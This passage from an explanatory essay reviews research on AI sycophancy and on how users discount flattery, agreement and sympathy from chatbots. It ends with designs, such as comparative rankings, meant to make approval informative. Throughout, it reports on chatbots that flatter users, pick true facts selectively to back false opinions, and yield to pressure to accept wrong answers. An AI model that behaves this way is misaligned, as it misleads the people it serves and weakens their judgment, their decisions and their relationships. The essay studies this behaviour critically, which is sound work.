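The researchers also simulated a chatbot that never invents anything. When it flatters, it reports whichever of the two true facts better supports the user's opinion. The table, derived from their assumptions, compares three chatbots, two of which flatter in every reply.

| | Impartial | Invents support | Selects true facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports a true opinion | 60% | 100% | 84% |
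| Supports a false opinion | 40% | 100% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of support | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Likelihood ratio of an opposing fact | 0.67 | never gives one | 0.44 |

Selective facts misled the naive user less often than invented facts did, but they misled the informed user more often. The chatbot that invents support is easy to notice because it agrees with everything. The selective chatbot supports a false opinion 64% of the time, and a hundred replies are too few to distinguish that from an impartial chatbot supporting a true opinion 60% of the time. The selective chatbot's support is also real evidence, though weaker than it seems, so the user would be wrong to ignore it.

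If a user thinks a silent friend is angry, an assistant might mention that the friend also ignored a birthday message but leave out the friend's new job, which could also explain the silence. Checking the assistant's claims wouldn't reveal the omission, because the friend did ignore the message.

Real users may also miss flattery that an ideal reasoner would spot. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. At that rate, the informed user in the simulation would have become skeptical. The comparison is loose, since a flattering phrase isn't the same as invented evidence, and the researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong. Chandra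 and colleagues also mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

### Agreement in the form of examples

An assistant can agree with a user without saying so, by offering examples that fit what the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a user who states a hypothesis, receives an example the assistant has drawn from the cases the hypothesis predicts, and treats it as independent evidence about the world.

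Suppose users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it. Averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the examples they might get in return,

probability of a hypothesis after the example = its probability before

Examples chosen to fit a user's guess only repeat what the user already believes, so a large group of users gets no closer to the truth, even though each user grows surer of whichever hypothesis they happened to state. A user who says they suspect that magazines prefer sad endings, for instance, may get a list of prizewinning stories with sad endings, and then another. Even without vanity or wishful thinking, the user will grow surer if they assume that the assistant chose its examples without regard to their guess.

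Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people think of a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants gave a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from an assistant based on GPT-5.1. The assistant had different instructions in each of five groups.

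| What the assistant did | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed its default behavior | 5.9% |

Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default assistant, a difference too large to be due to chance. More participants dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but even if all the dropouts had stayed and failed, about 25% of the random group would have found the rule.

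The evidence from the other comparisons is weaker. The theory's most direct prediction is that examples chosen to contradict a guess will help more than examples chosen to fit it, but the difference between the two (14.1% versus 8.4%) was not statistically significant. Neither was the difference between examples chosen to fit a guess (8.4%) and the default assistant (5.9%). The default assistant did significantly worse than the assistant that contradicted people's guesses only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

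Participants whose assistant praised their thinking, under instructions to make them feel intelligent and correct, did no worse than those with the default assistant. Their rate was twice as high, although with about a hundred people in each group that could easily be chance. If flattering language were the main problem, they should have done especially badly. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone.

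Confidence also moved in the wrong direction with the default assistant, rising by 5.4 points, while it fell by 56.8 points with random examples. The people who saw random examples were right to become less sure, because most of them still hadn't found the rule. Those using the default assistant had even more reason for doubt. However, nobody had warned them that the examples might depend on their guesses, so the experiment can't show whether people would discount such examples if they knew.

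### Quarrels

The best-known evidence that approval affects people's judgment comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), a study of personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figures behind this claim are differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models did so in 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%, according to the counts in the researchers' 2025 preprint. The gap is 48 percentage points, which means the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The models also cleared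 51% of the people whom a Reddit forum had blamed, and endorsed 47% of a set of questionable actions such as forging a supervisor's signature. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, which is probably where the 49% comes from.

The 87% excludes replies that took no clear side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the requests for advice. When the researchers counted all the replies, nine of the 11 models still explicitly affirmed users more often than people did, and two did so less often.

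In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the narrator, such as telling family members about a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had recently miscarried. They then read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the assistant to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the difference between the effects of approval and blame, in points on a seven-point scale.

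| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received blame. As with the number puzzle, the content of the assistant's response mattered more than its warmth. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

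#### How much of the effect is a failure to discount?

These results show that approval and blame have different effects, but they would also affect an ideal reasoner differently. Suppose an assistant approves of 51% of people who are in the wrong and, to invent a figure, 90% of those who are in the right. Someone who starts at even odds should put their chance of being in the right at 64% after approval and 17% after blame. The two groups would end up 47 points apart even if everyone discounted perfectly, and most of that gap would come from the blame.

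To measure a failure to discount approval, researchers would need to know how far the approval moved people from where they began. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) has since compared a sycophantic assistant with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, but it focuses on how people approach their close relationships.

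The experiment with labels gives more direct evidence about discounting. Every reply came from an AI, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted its source less, rated the reply lower and were less likely to want advice from the same source again. Yet the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. They apparently trusted the adviser less but gave its advice as much weight. However, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the label identified the source only as an AI, with no mention that it tended to take people's side.

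Approval also increased trust in the assistant. After the live conversations, participants who had received approval rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher than those who had received blame did, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Users who discount for flattery should instead become more suspicious of an assistant that takes their side.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. In the first of its three experiments, 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control before and after a short conversation, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one that validated their views and some to one that challenged them. The comparison group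 talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The other two experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the three experiments had 3,285 participants in total.

Conversations with the validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. People also came away thinking better of their own intelligence and empathy. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. If people discount advice from sources they consider biased, these participants would have discounted the challenging chatbots, even though they had more reason to discount the validating ones.

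The third experiment separated facts from validation by having some chatbots give one-sided facts and others agree or disagree without giving any. The facts accounted for most of the change in people's opinions, and the validation for most of their enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle and the simulation, in which selected evidence misled people more effectively than compliments or made-up information. It also suggests that people may be fairly good at discounting agreement that comes without facts.

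### Decisions for money

Ordinary assistants may mislead people less than these specially instructed ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make a selection of decisions from a set of 30 that economists have often studied, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

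The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it, in agreeable and flattering language. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than if they hadn't talked to an AI. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to push people further apart.

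Sycophancy did affect participants. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, its moderating effect shrank so much that the results could not be distinguished from those of people who hadn't talked to an AI. The researchers think the ordinary AI's useful information outweighed its bias.

Discounting could be part of the explanation. An argument against the user's leaning is stronger evidence when it comes from an assistant that usually takes the user's side, just as an opposing fact from the selective chatbot was stronger evidence than one from the impartial chatbot. But the same result would appear if participants had already thought of the arguments for their own side and learned only from the others, and the experiment can't distinguish these two explanations.

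The finding also limits what we can conclude about everyday use from the experiments on quarrels and politics. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes only from models instructed to flatter or challenge, not from standard models. The risk may still be greater in personal conflicts than in investment decisions, because the assistant gets one side of the story and may have few opposing facts to offer.

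### When users lose trust

Some users do become suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people talk to an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either kept its position or changed it to match the user's. People found the complimentary assistant less authentic and trusted it less when it changed its position, but they found the neutral one more authentic and trusted it more when it did so.

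The compliments seem to have alerted people to the flattery. Without them, users may have thought they had persuaded the assistant when it came around to their view. This suggests that users discount agreement more when it comes with praise, and that a developer could make an assistant's agreement more persuasive, but no more accurate, by removing the compliments.

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, studied 100 people, some of whom used a model that gave incorrect answers to match what they seemed to believe. They relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less afterward, while trust rose among those who used an ordinary model.

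When people see no obvious mistakes to judge by, they may trust the less reliable assistant more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to adopt each of three personalities and compared them with its default behavior. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions, the version instructed to be objective got 82% right, compared with 60% for the default version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

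In the researchers' first experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions. In the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly differently from the default, despite the very large difference in accuracy under pressure. This is partly because the tasks gave them little chance to notice the difference, since the policy questions had no single correct answer and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback.

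### Why people discount too little

People may not discount an assistant's approval because they don't know they have reason to. This would fit the participants who saw validating chatbots as unbiased and those who trusted the neutral assistant that kept shifting toward their view. If so, people should discount approval once they know how freely an assistant gives it.

An early experiment suggests that unawareness isn't the full explanation. In *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. People in the flattery group knew the praise was unrelated to their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got plain feedback. Their responses were similar to those of people who got sincere praise.

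Participants could reasonably feel better after the praise, since even an empty compliment can be pleasant. Their belief that they had performed better is harder to defend, because the praise gave them no evidence of it. But with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed some discounting, and it tested simple praise from a computer that nobody would have mistaken for an expert.

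Another explanation is that people enjoy approval too much to question it. Chandra and colleagues quote a user who said a chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Enjoyment probably helps explain why people return to flattering assistants, but it explains less well why they believe them. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, validation made conversations more enjoyable, but people changed their opinions mostly because of the facts.

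People also seem to want only a limited amount of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate extra flattery any higher. In the study of quarrels, people strongly preferred an assistant that approved of their actions, but it was compared with one that condemned them. Users may mainly dislike criticism, in which case a company would gain more by having its assistant avoid criticism than add compliments.

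A third explanation is that people mistake agreement for objectivity, which can happen without any vanity. Suppose a user is 80% sure that a landlord has two weeks to return a deposit, and asks an adviser who is equally likely to be good or poor. A good adviser is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50%. If the adviser agrees, the user should raise their estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to 60%, because a good adviser is more likely than a poor one to agree with someone who is probably right.

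Now suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good, poor or a flatterer who always agrees. If the adviser agrees, the chance that they are good stays at 33%, while the chance that they are a flatterer rises from 33% to 45%. So a user who trusts an assistant more because it agrees may be reasoning well but not considering that it could be a flatterer. In that case, the user misjudges the assistant's objectivity because they are unaware of that possibility, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

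The direct evidence about objectivity is mixed. In the experiment with labels, approval and blame had larger effects on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, so something else about those participants could be responsible. Cheng and colleagues write that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. But when they counted such remarks for the preprint, they found them in only 7% of participants' comments about the approving assistant and 8% of comments about the disapproving one, not a significant difference.

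### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a better experiment, researchers would set how often the assistant praised good and bad stories. Participants would write short stories, and editors would label the best 30% as good. For some participants, the assistant would praise nearly every story, like assistant A in the earlier example. For others, it would praise most of the good stories and few of the bad ones, like assistant B. The praise would be worded identically in both groups. Participants would estimate the chance that a story was good before and after the assistant's reply, and earn money for accuracy. Another group would make both estimates without a reply.

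Half the participants would learn the assistant's praise rates, and the rest would guess how many bad stories in a hundred it would praise. Separately, half of all participants would judge a stranger's story instead of their own.

Someone whose estimate starts at 0.30 should raise it only to 0.31 after praise from assistant A. Suppose people raise it to 0.45 on average. If they don't know how often A praises bad stories, they will guess a rate that is far too low, and learning the true rate will bring their estimates back to about 0.31, whoever wrote the story. If the cause is that they enjoy praise, people who know the rate will still overestimate their own stories but not a stranger's. If they mistake agreement for objectivity, their guess about A's rate will depend on whether its verdict matched their own, even when the story is a stranger's and the praise can't flatter them.

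The same design would work for agreement, with true and false claims about deposits in place of stories. People might discount agreement less than praise, since when an assistant changed its position to match theirs, Sun and Wang's participants became suspicious only if it also complimented them.

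## Do users discount care from a machine?

Users often fail to discount an assistant's praise and agreement, but they do seem to discount its sympathy. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent research and describes two opposing effects. People rate sympathetic replies by AI as more empathic than replies by other people, but they rate the same reply as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it.

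### The same words under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received a reply. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models.

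The gap is modest. It was 0.34 standard deviations in the first study, which had 725 participants. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different model and found a gap of 0.47 among 272 people. Participants who thought a person had replied rated the reply's empathy at 9.15 out of 10 on average, while those who thought an AI had replied rated it at 8.46, which is less than a tenth lower.

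The label affected some kinds of empathy more than others. In one study, Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasized understanding the participant's feelings, sharing them, or wanting to help. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they were labeled as human. Zhao found a similar pattern. If a user's friend has stopped answering messages, the AI label should therefore make "it makes sense that you keep checking your phone" lose less of its perceived empathy than "my heart aches for you".

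Part of this discount reflects accurate answers to the question. Someone who knows that a machine wrote the reply has good reason to give a low rating when asked whether the writer shared their feelings, even if the words comforted them. Participants' reports of their own emotions are better evidence that the label makes the reply less comforting.

Because an AI wrote all the replies, these comparisons can't show whether a person would have done better. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied both the real author and the label. AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from people did, partly because the AI offered emotional support without giving many practical suggestions. But believing that a message came from an AI made people feel less heard. USC (2024) reports that the two effects essentially canceled out. A user who knows that an assistant wrote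 "this sounds painful" may therefore feel about as heard as if an untrained stranger had replied.

#### A weaker effect on bystanders

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found a smaller discount in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Participants read advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, which had 641 participants after exclusions, the source label made no significant difference to any rating. But the researchers had excluded 31% of the original participants because they couldn't recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss.

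The second experiment, with 500 participants, showed the label on every page. This time the AI label lowered ratings of the advice's overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, and of its emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Ratings of the author's understanding and concern didn't fall significantly, though the result for concern narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold.

These participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used outside readers, who preferred the AI's replies even when they knew an AI had written them. A bystander loses nothing when sympathy turns out to come from a machine, whereas the recipient may have hoped that somebody cared. That could explain why Rubin's participants minded more, although the experiments differ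 in other ways too.

### Choosing the reply that rates lower

The label experiments assigned people a source, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let them choose one in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They picked a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and received a reply from that source. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own and chose a source for each, knowing that they would later receive real replies to two of them.

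| Study | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in rated quality or empathy (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Imagined situations | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2. Imagined situations | 58% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3. Imagined situations, human replies selected for quality | 62% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

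People chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. However, about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time.

The AI's lead in the first two studies was partly due to the human replies it was compared with. Five research assistants had each written 40 replies to imaginary people, and their later replies may have been less heartfelt. When the researchers used human replies selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders, most of the AI's lead disappeared. People also rated only the replies they had asked for. If they chose the AI mainly when they expected it to do well, its ratings would be higher than if the researchers had assigned the source.

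The choices and ratings needn't conflict, because a person can think one letter is better written and still prefer to hear from the other writer. In Wenger's studies, participants did not reliably rate the AI's replies above high-quality human ones on how authentic the replies felt or how connected they felt to the writer.

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one. Many chose to wait, some just to have a person read about their experience without replying. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious. Saying you would wait is much easier than waiting, but these choices suggest that many people want something from a human reader that better wording can't replace.

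### Is cost the reason?

Perry argues that people discount an AI's sympathy because it takes no effort. Perry's experiments varying effort are the most direct test so far, but the published abstract doesn't include effect sizes or show how much of the gap between human and AI labels would remain if people thought both sources had made the same effort.

Wenger's studies offer some evidence that effort counts for more when a person makes it. In the second study, each additional point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 points higher for human replies, but only 0.59 points higher for AI replies. This is only a correlation, and participants may have inferred the effort from how much they liked the reply.

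However, participants in the same studies thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, and they still chose humans more often. If they really believed this, a lack of effort can't be why they avoided the AI. But they may have misunderstood the question and estimated how hard a person would have had to work to write the AI's reply.

Effort alone also can't easily explain why people respond differently to different kinds of empathy from AI. Understanding someone's situation takes a person time and attention, just as comforting them does. If people marked down AI replies for being effortless, they should also have marked down the replies that showed understanding, but they barely did.

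People may also reward effort without treating it as evidence. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) compared promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients trusted senders more often when their promises took more effort, although those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they didn't believe that the more effortful promises were more likely to be trustworthy. Effort could likewise make sympathy more welcome, even if the recipient infers nothing about how much the sender cares.

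#### Feeling, friendship and dislike

The belief that a machine has no feelings explains the pattern better. It accounts for the loss when a reply claims to share someone's pain and, if people assume that concern requires feeling, the loss when a reply expresses concern. It also fits the participants who would wait just to have a person read their story, since a reader can be moved without writing anything.

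*Empathy as a predictive signal* emphasizes another possible reason, the lack of a future relationship. An assistant can't offer the usual kind of friendship, but neither could the anonymous strangers in most of these experiments. People may still respond to a stranger's sympathy out of habit, as they would to a neighbor's. If so, the explanation could still be right, but it would be hard to test with strangers.

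Some people may dislike anything that comes from AI. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that an AI label lowered the perceived empathy of medical advice by 0.27 standard deviations and its perceived reliability by 0.28. Labeling the advice as the joint work of a human and an AI lowered both by about as much. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label also made news headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. Since headlines don't express care, at least part of the label's effect probably has nothing to do with care.

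But general dislike should lower every rating, and the label had no effect on how comprehensible people found the medical advice. The label seems to matter most for qualities readers can't judge from the text. They can tell whether advice is clear or whether a reply has understood their situation, but they have to rely on what they believe about the source to decide whether the advice is medically sound or whether the writer feels anything.

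To find out how much effort matters, researchers could give participants the same reply but tell them it came from a person who spent 20 minutes writing it, a person who picked it from a list in 20 seconds, or an AI. The quick human reply should do as badly as the AI's if people miss the effort, but keep most of its advantage if they miss the feeling. Giving other participants printer repair instructions under the same labels would measure general dislike of AI, and telling some pairs that they would talk again next week would test how much a future relationship matters.

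### When people forget to ask who wrote it

Recipients can discount a machine's sympathy only if it occurs to them that a machine might have written the message. Zhu and Molnar (2025) studied this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, using messages that people send one another. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness, which the researchers combined into a scale with an average of about 0.

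| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
| --- | --- |
| Alex wrote the email without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex might have used AI | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the entire email | −0.94 |

Participants who learned that AI had written the email thought much less of Alex. Those who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favorably as those who knew Alex had written every word. Yet 72% of all participants had used a chatbot in the past two weeks, and 46% had used one to write or edit a message to someone.

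A reminder that Alex might have used AI made participants more critical. If their impression was a weighted average of the impressions in the two certain cases, they thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written the email:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

A guess of 19% looks reasonable, though Zhu and Molnar consider it too trusting because 46% of participants had used AI for their own messages. That 46% includes anyone who had done so even once. On average, participants had used AI for messages on 2.25 of the past 14 days, or 16% of days, and had presumably written some messages themselves on those days. The participants who discounted too little were those without a reminder, who didn't discount at all.

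Some people suspect AI involvement without being prompted. Rubin's participants rated a supposedly human reply lower if they believed AI had helped with it, though Zhao found no significant effect of this kind in the smaller replication. Steigman quotes Perry's worry that messages may seem less sincere as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them. Zhu and Molnar's participants were still far from assuming this in late 2024.

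The label experiments may overstate how much users discount a chatbot's care, because they draw attention to the source just before people judge the reply. Someone who opens ChatGPT upset about a friend's silence knows that a machine will answer, but may stop thinking about it halfway through a long conversation. Zhu and Molnar's participants also knew that such tools existed, and most of them applied that knowledge only after a reminder.

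### Strangers and daily users

According to the Association for Psychological Science, nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Many of them have talked with their assistant before, but most of the experiments tested a single reply, and the human they compared the AI with was a stranger.

Longer exchanges can produce a different result. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies of support after small slights and rude remarks, with 3,341 participants in total. Four of the studies used real interactions. People were less afraid of being judged when the support came from an AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI and were pleasantly surprised, which made its support seem more effective.

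If users believe that an assistant has no real opinion of them, they can't take its sympathy as a sign that it thinks well of them, but they also don't have to fear that it secretly thinks badly of them. After an embarrassing argument with a friend, not being judged may matter more to them than being reassured.

The pleasant surprise probably wears off, because a user who has heard "this sounds painful" every evening for a month no longer expects little from the assistant. Raveendhran and Foulk measured outcomes immediately after each interaction and caution that their results may not extend to sustained support or more serious troubles.

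Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to be enough to remove the preference for human empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent users of AI were no more willing than others to choose its empathy. But general use includes writing code and planning holidays, which needn't involve attachment. In the 28-day study by Shi, Fang and colleagues, where the conversations were personal, people's preferences did shift toward AI. Yin and colleagues also found a smaller penalty for the AI label among people who felt more positively about AI, a group that probably includes anyone who confides in an assistant daily.

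The protesters who mourned GPT-4o may not have been typical users, but they show that knowing an assistant is a machine doesn't always prevent attachment. People who talk to an assistant every day probably discount its care less than participants in a label experiment do. Nobody has yet compared the two options those users have in daily life, an assistant that remembers last week's conversation and a friend who may be clumsier with words. Cameron suspects that many people would accept less skillful empathy from a best friend because it comes from someone who knows them.

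### Why care loses more than approval

The contrast with praise and agreement is weaker than it first appears. In Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, an AI label also lowered people's ratings of the advice but did not significantly change its influence. Studies of sympathy mostly measure ratings and feelings, which a label affects for sympathy as well as for praise and agreement. They rarely measure whether the recipient comes to believe that the sender cares.

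Still, users have good reason to discount sympathy more than praise or agreement when they learn that the sender is a machine. Sympathy is partly a claim that the sender feels concern, and being a machine bears directly on whether that claim is true. It reveals much less about whether the user's story is good or whether the user is right about the landlord's deadline.

Suppose a user thinks that half of the strangers who might reply would be concerned, and that concerned strangers are three times as likely as indifferent ones to write "this sounds painful". After reading those words, the user should put the chance that the stranger is concerned at 75%. If the user thinks there is only a 2% chance that an AI can be concerned, the same likelihood ratio raises it to just 6%, so knowing that the reply came from an AI affects the user's estimate more than the words do.

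People widely believe that machines lack feelings, so a "written by AI" label can lead them to discount warmth. The label doesn't tell them how much to discount agreement, such as "yes, your landlord has two weeks", because that depends on how often the assistant agrees with false claims. Few people know this rate for a particular assistant, and users may even expect a machine to be more objective than a friend.

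This explanation fits the larger losses for shared feeling and concern, and the small loss for understanding. It also makes effort secondary, since most people would still think a machine felt nothing even if it worked hard on every sentence. Researchers could test this by having one assistant give the same participants praise, agreement and sympathy, and measuring what they believe after each. If the explanation is right, telling participants that the assistant has no feelings should change little, because most already assume it, while telling them that it praises 90% of bad stories should make them discount its praise much more.

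## Designs that would make approval informative

Telling users that an assistant praises 90% of bad stories might help them discount its praise, but it wouldn't make the praise more useful. To make praise informative, a developer has to widen the gap between how often the assistant praises good work and how often it praises bad work.

Making the assistant less generous doesn't by itself make its approval informative. Suppose the developer of assistant A from the earlier example makes it withhold 30% of its praise at random. As before, three in ten drafts are good.

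| | Assistant A | A, withholding 30% of its praise | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of good drafts it praises | 95% | 66.5% | 80% |
| Share of bad drafts it praises | 90% | 63% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of praise | 1.06 | 1.06 | 4 |
| Probability that the draft is good, after praise | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Probability that the draft is good, after no praise | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

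Random withholding reduces the rates at which A praises good and bad drafts by the same factor, so A's praise remains just as uninformative. It also makes A's criticism less useful, because most of it is now random. A criticized draft now has a 0.28 chance of being good, up from 0.18.

If A withheld 58% of its praise at random, it would criticize about as many drafts as B does, but its likelihood ratio would still be 1.06. Counting criticisms is therefore not enough to recognize calibrated disagreement. How firmly the assistant criticizes also has to depend on how strong its grounds are. For example, if the rules on deposits depend on where the user lives, the assistant should say that two weeks may be wrong, and say a flat "no" only where the law is clear.

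### Asking which is better

A user with two stories can ask which is better instead of whether either is good. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that the answer can be credible even if the speaker's praise for a single story would be uninformative, because ranking one story higher means ranking the other lower.

Suppose each of two stories is equally likely to have any merit from 0 to 1, and the assistant's training rewards it for raising the user's combined rating of them. The user at first rates each story at 1/2. If the assistant says the first is better, the user should change the ratings to 2/3 and 1/3. The opposite answer would reverse the ratings but leave their total at 1, so the assistant has nothing to gain by lying.

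Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010) proves that a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth is can always make some kind of credible comparison, provided the listener knows what the speaker wants. This holds even if the speaker favors one item. In their example, a news network gains four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as from exaggerating another. The audience's opinion of the favored scandal rises only slightly when the network plays it up, but the audience reacts strongly when the network plays up the other.

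Longer rankings convey more. If n stories have independent merits spread evenly from 0 to 1, a truthful ranking reduces the user's average squared error by

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

This comes to 33% for two stories, 67% for five and 82% for ten. In the earlier example, an assistant with a bias of 0.1 that graded stories one at a time reached 63%. A ranking of five stories can therefore be more informative than those grades, however strongly the assistant leans toward praise.

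However, the calculation assumes that the user already knows how good such stories tend to be. A beginner whose five stories are all weak learns only which is the least weak. The user could add a few stories by other people whose quality has already been judged, for example by a magazine that accepted or rejected them. But an assistant that tries to please its user would have a reason to rank the user's stories above the others. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that simple comparisons often fail when the speaker cares much more about some items than others, as with a professor who has a favorite student. The assistant should therefore not know which stories are the user's.

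Comparison can also help when the user has a decision to make. According to *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), a speaker who always wants the same outcome can't gain from talk alone if the listener has only two options, such as sending a story to a magazine or keeping it at home. A second story adds an option. Suppose the user will send a story only if they rate it above 0.6. They would send neither at 1/2, but after an honest comparison they would send the better one, which they now rate at 2/3. The user and an assistant that favors submissions are both better off. (The assistant may still pander by recommending the more conventional story, if the stories look different enough to begin with.)

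Real models can lose this advantage once the prompt reveals which item the user prefers. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) hinted at the user's opinion, then asked six models which of two answers to a question was better. Even the model least affected by the hints, Claude Opus 4.6, chose an answer about 1.8 times as often when the hint favored it as when the hint went against it. The hints affected these comparisons considerably more than they affected verdicts about personal quarrels. A user is therefore more likely to get an honest ranking if they don't reveal their favorite.

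### Rationing praise

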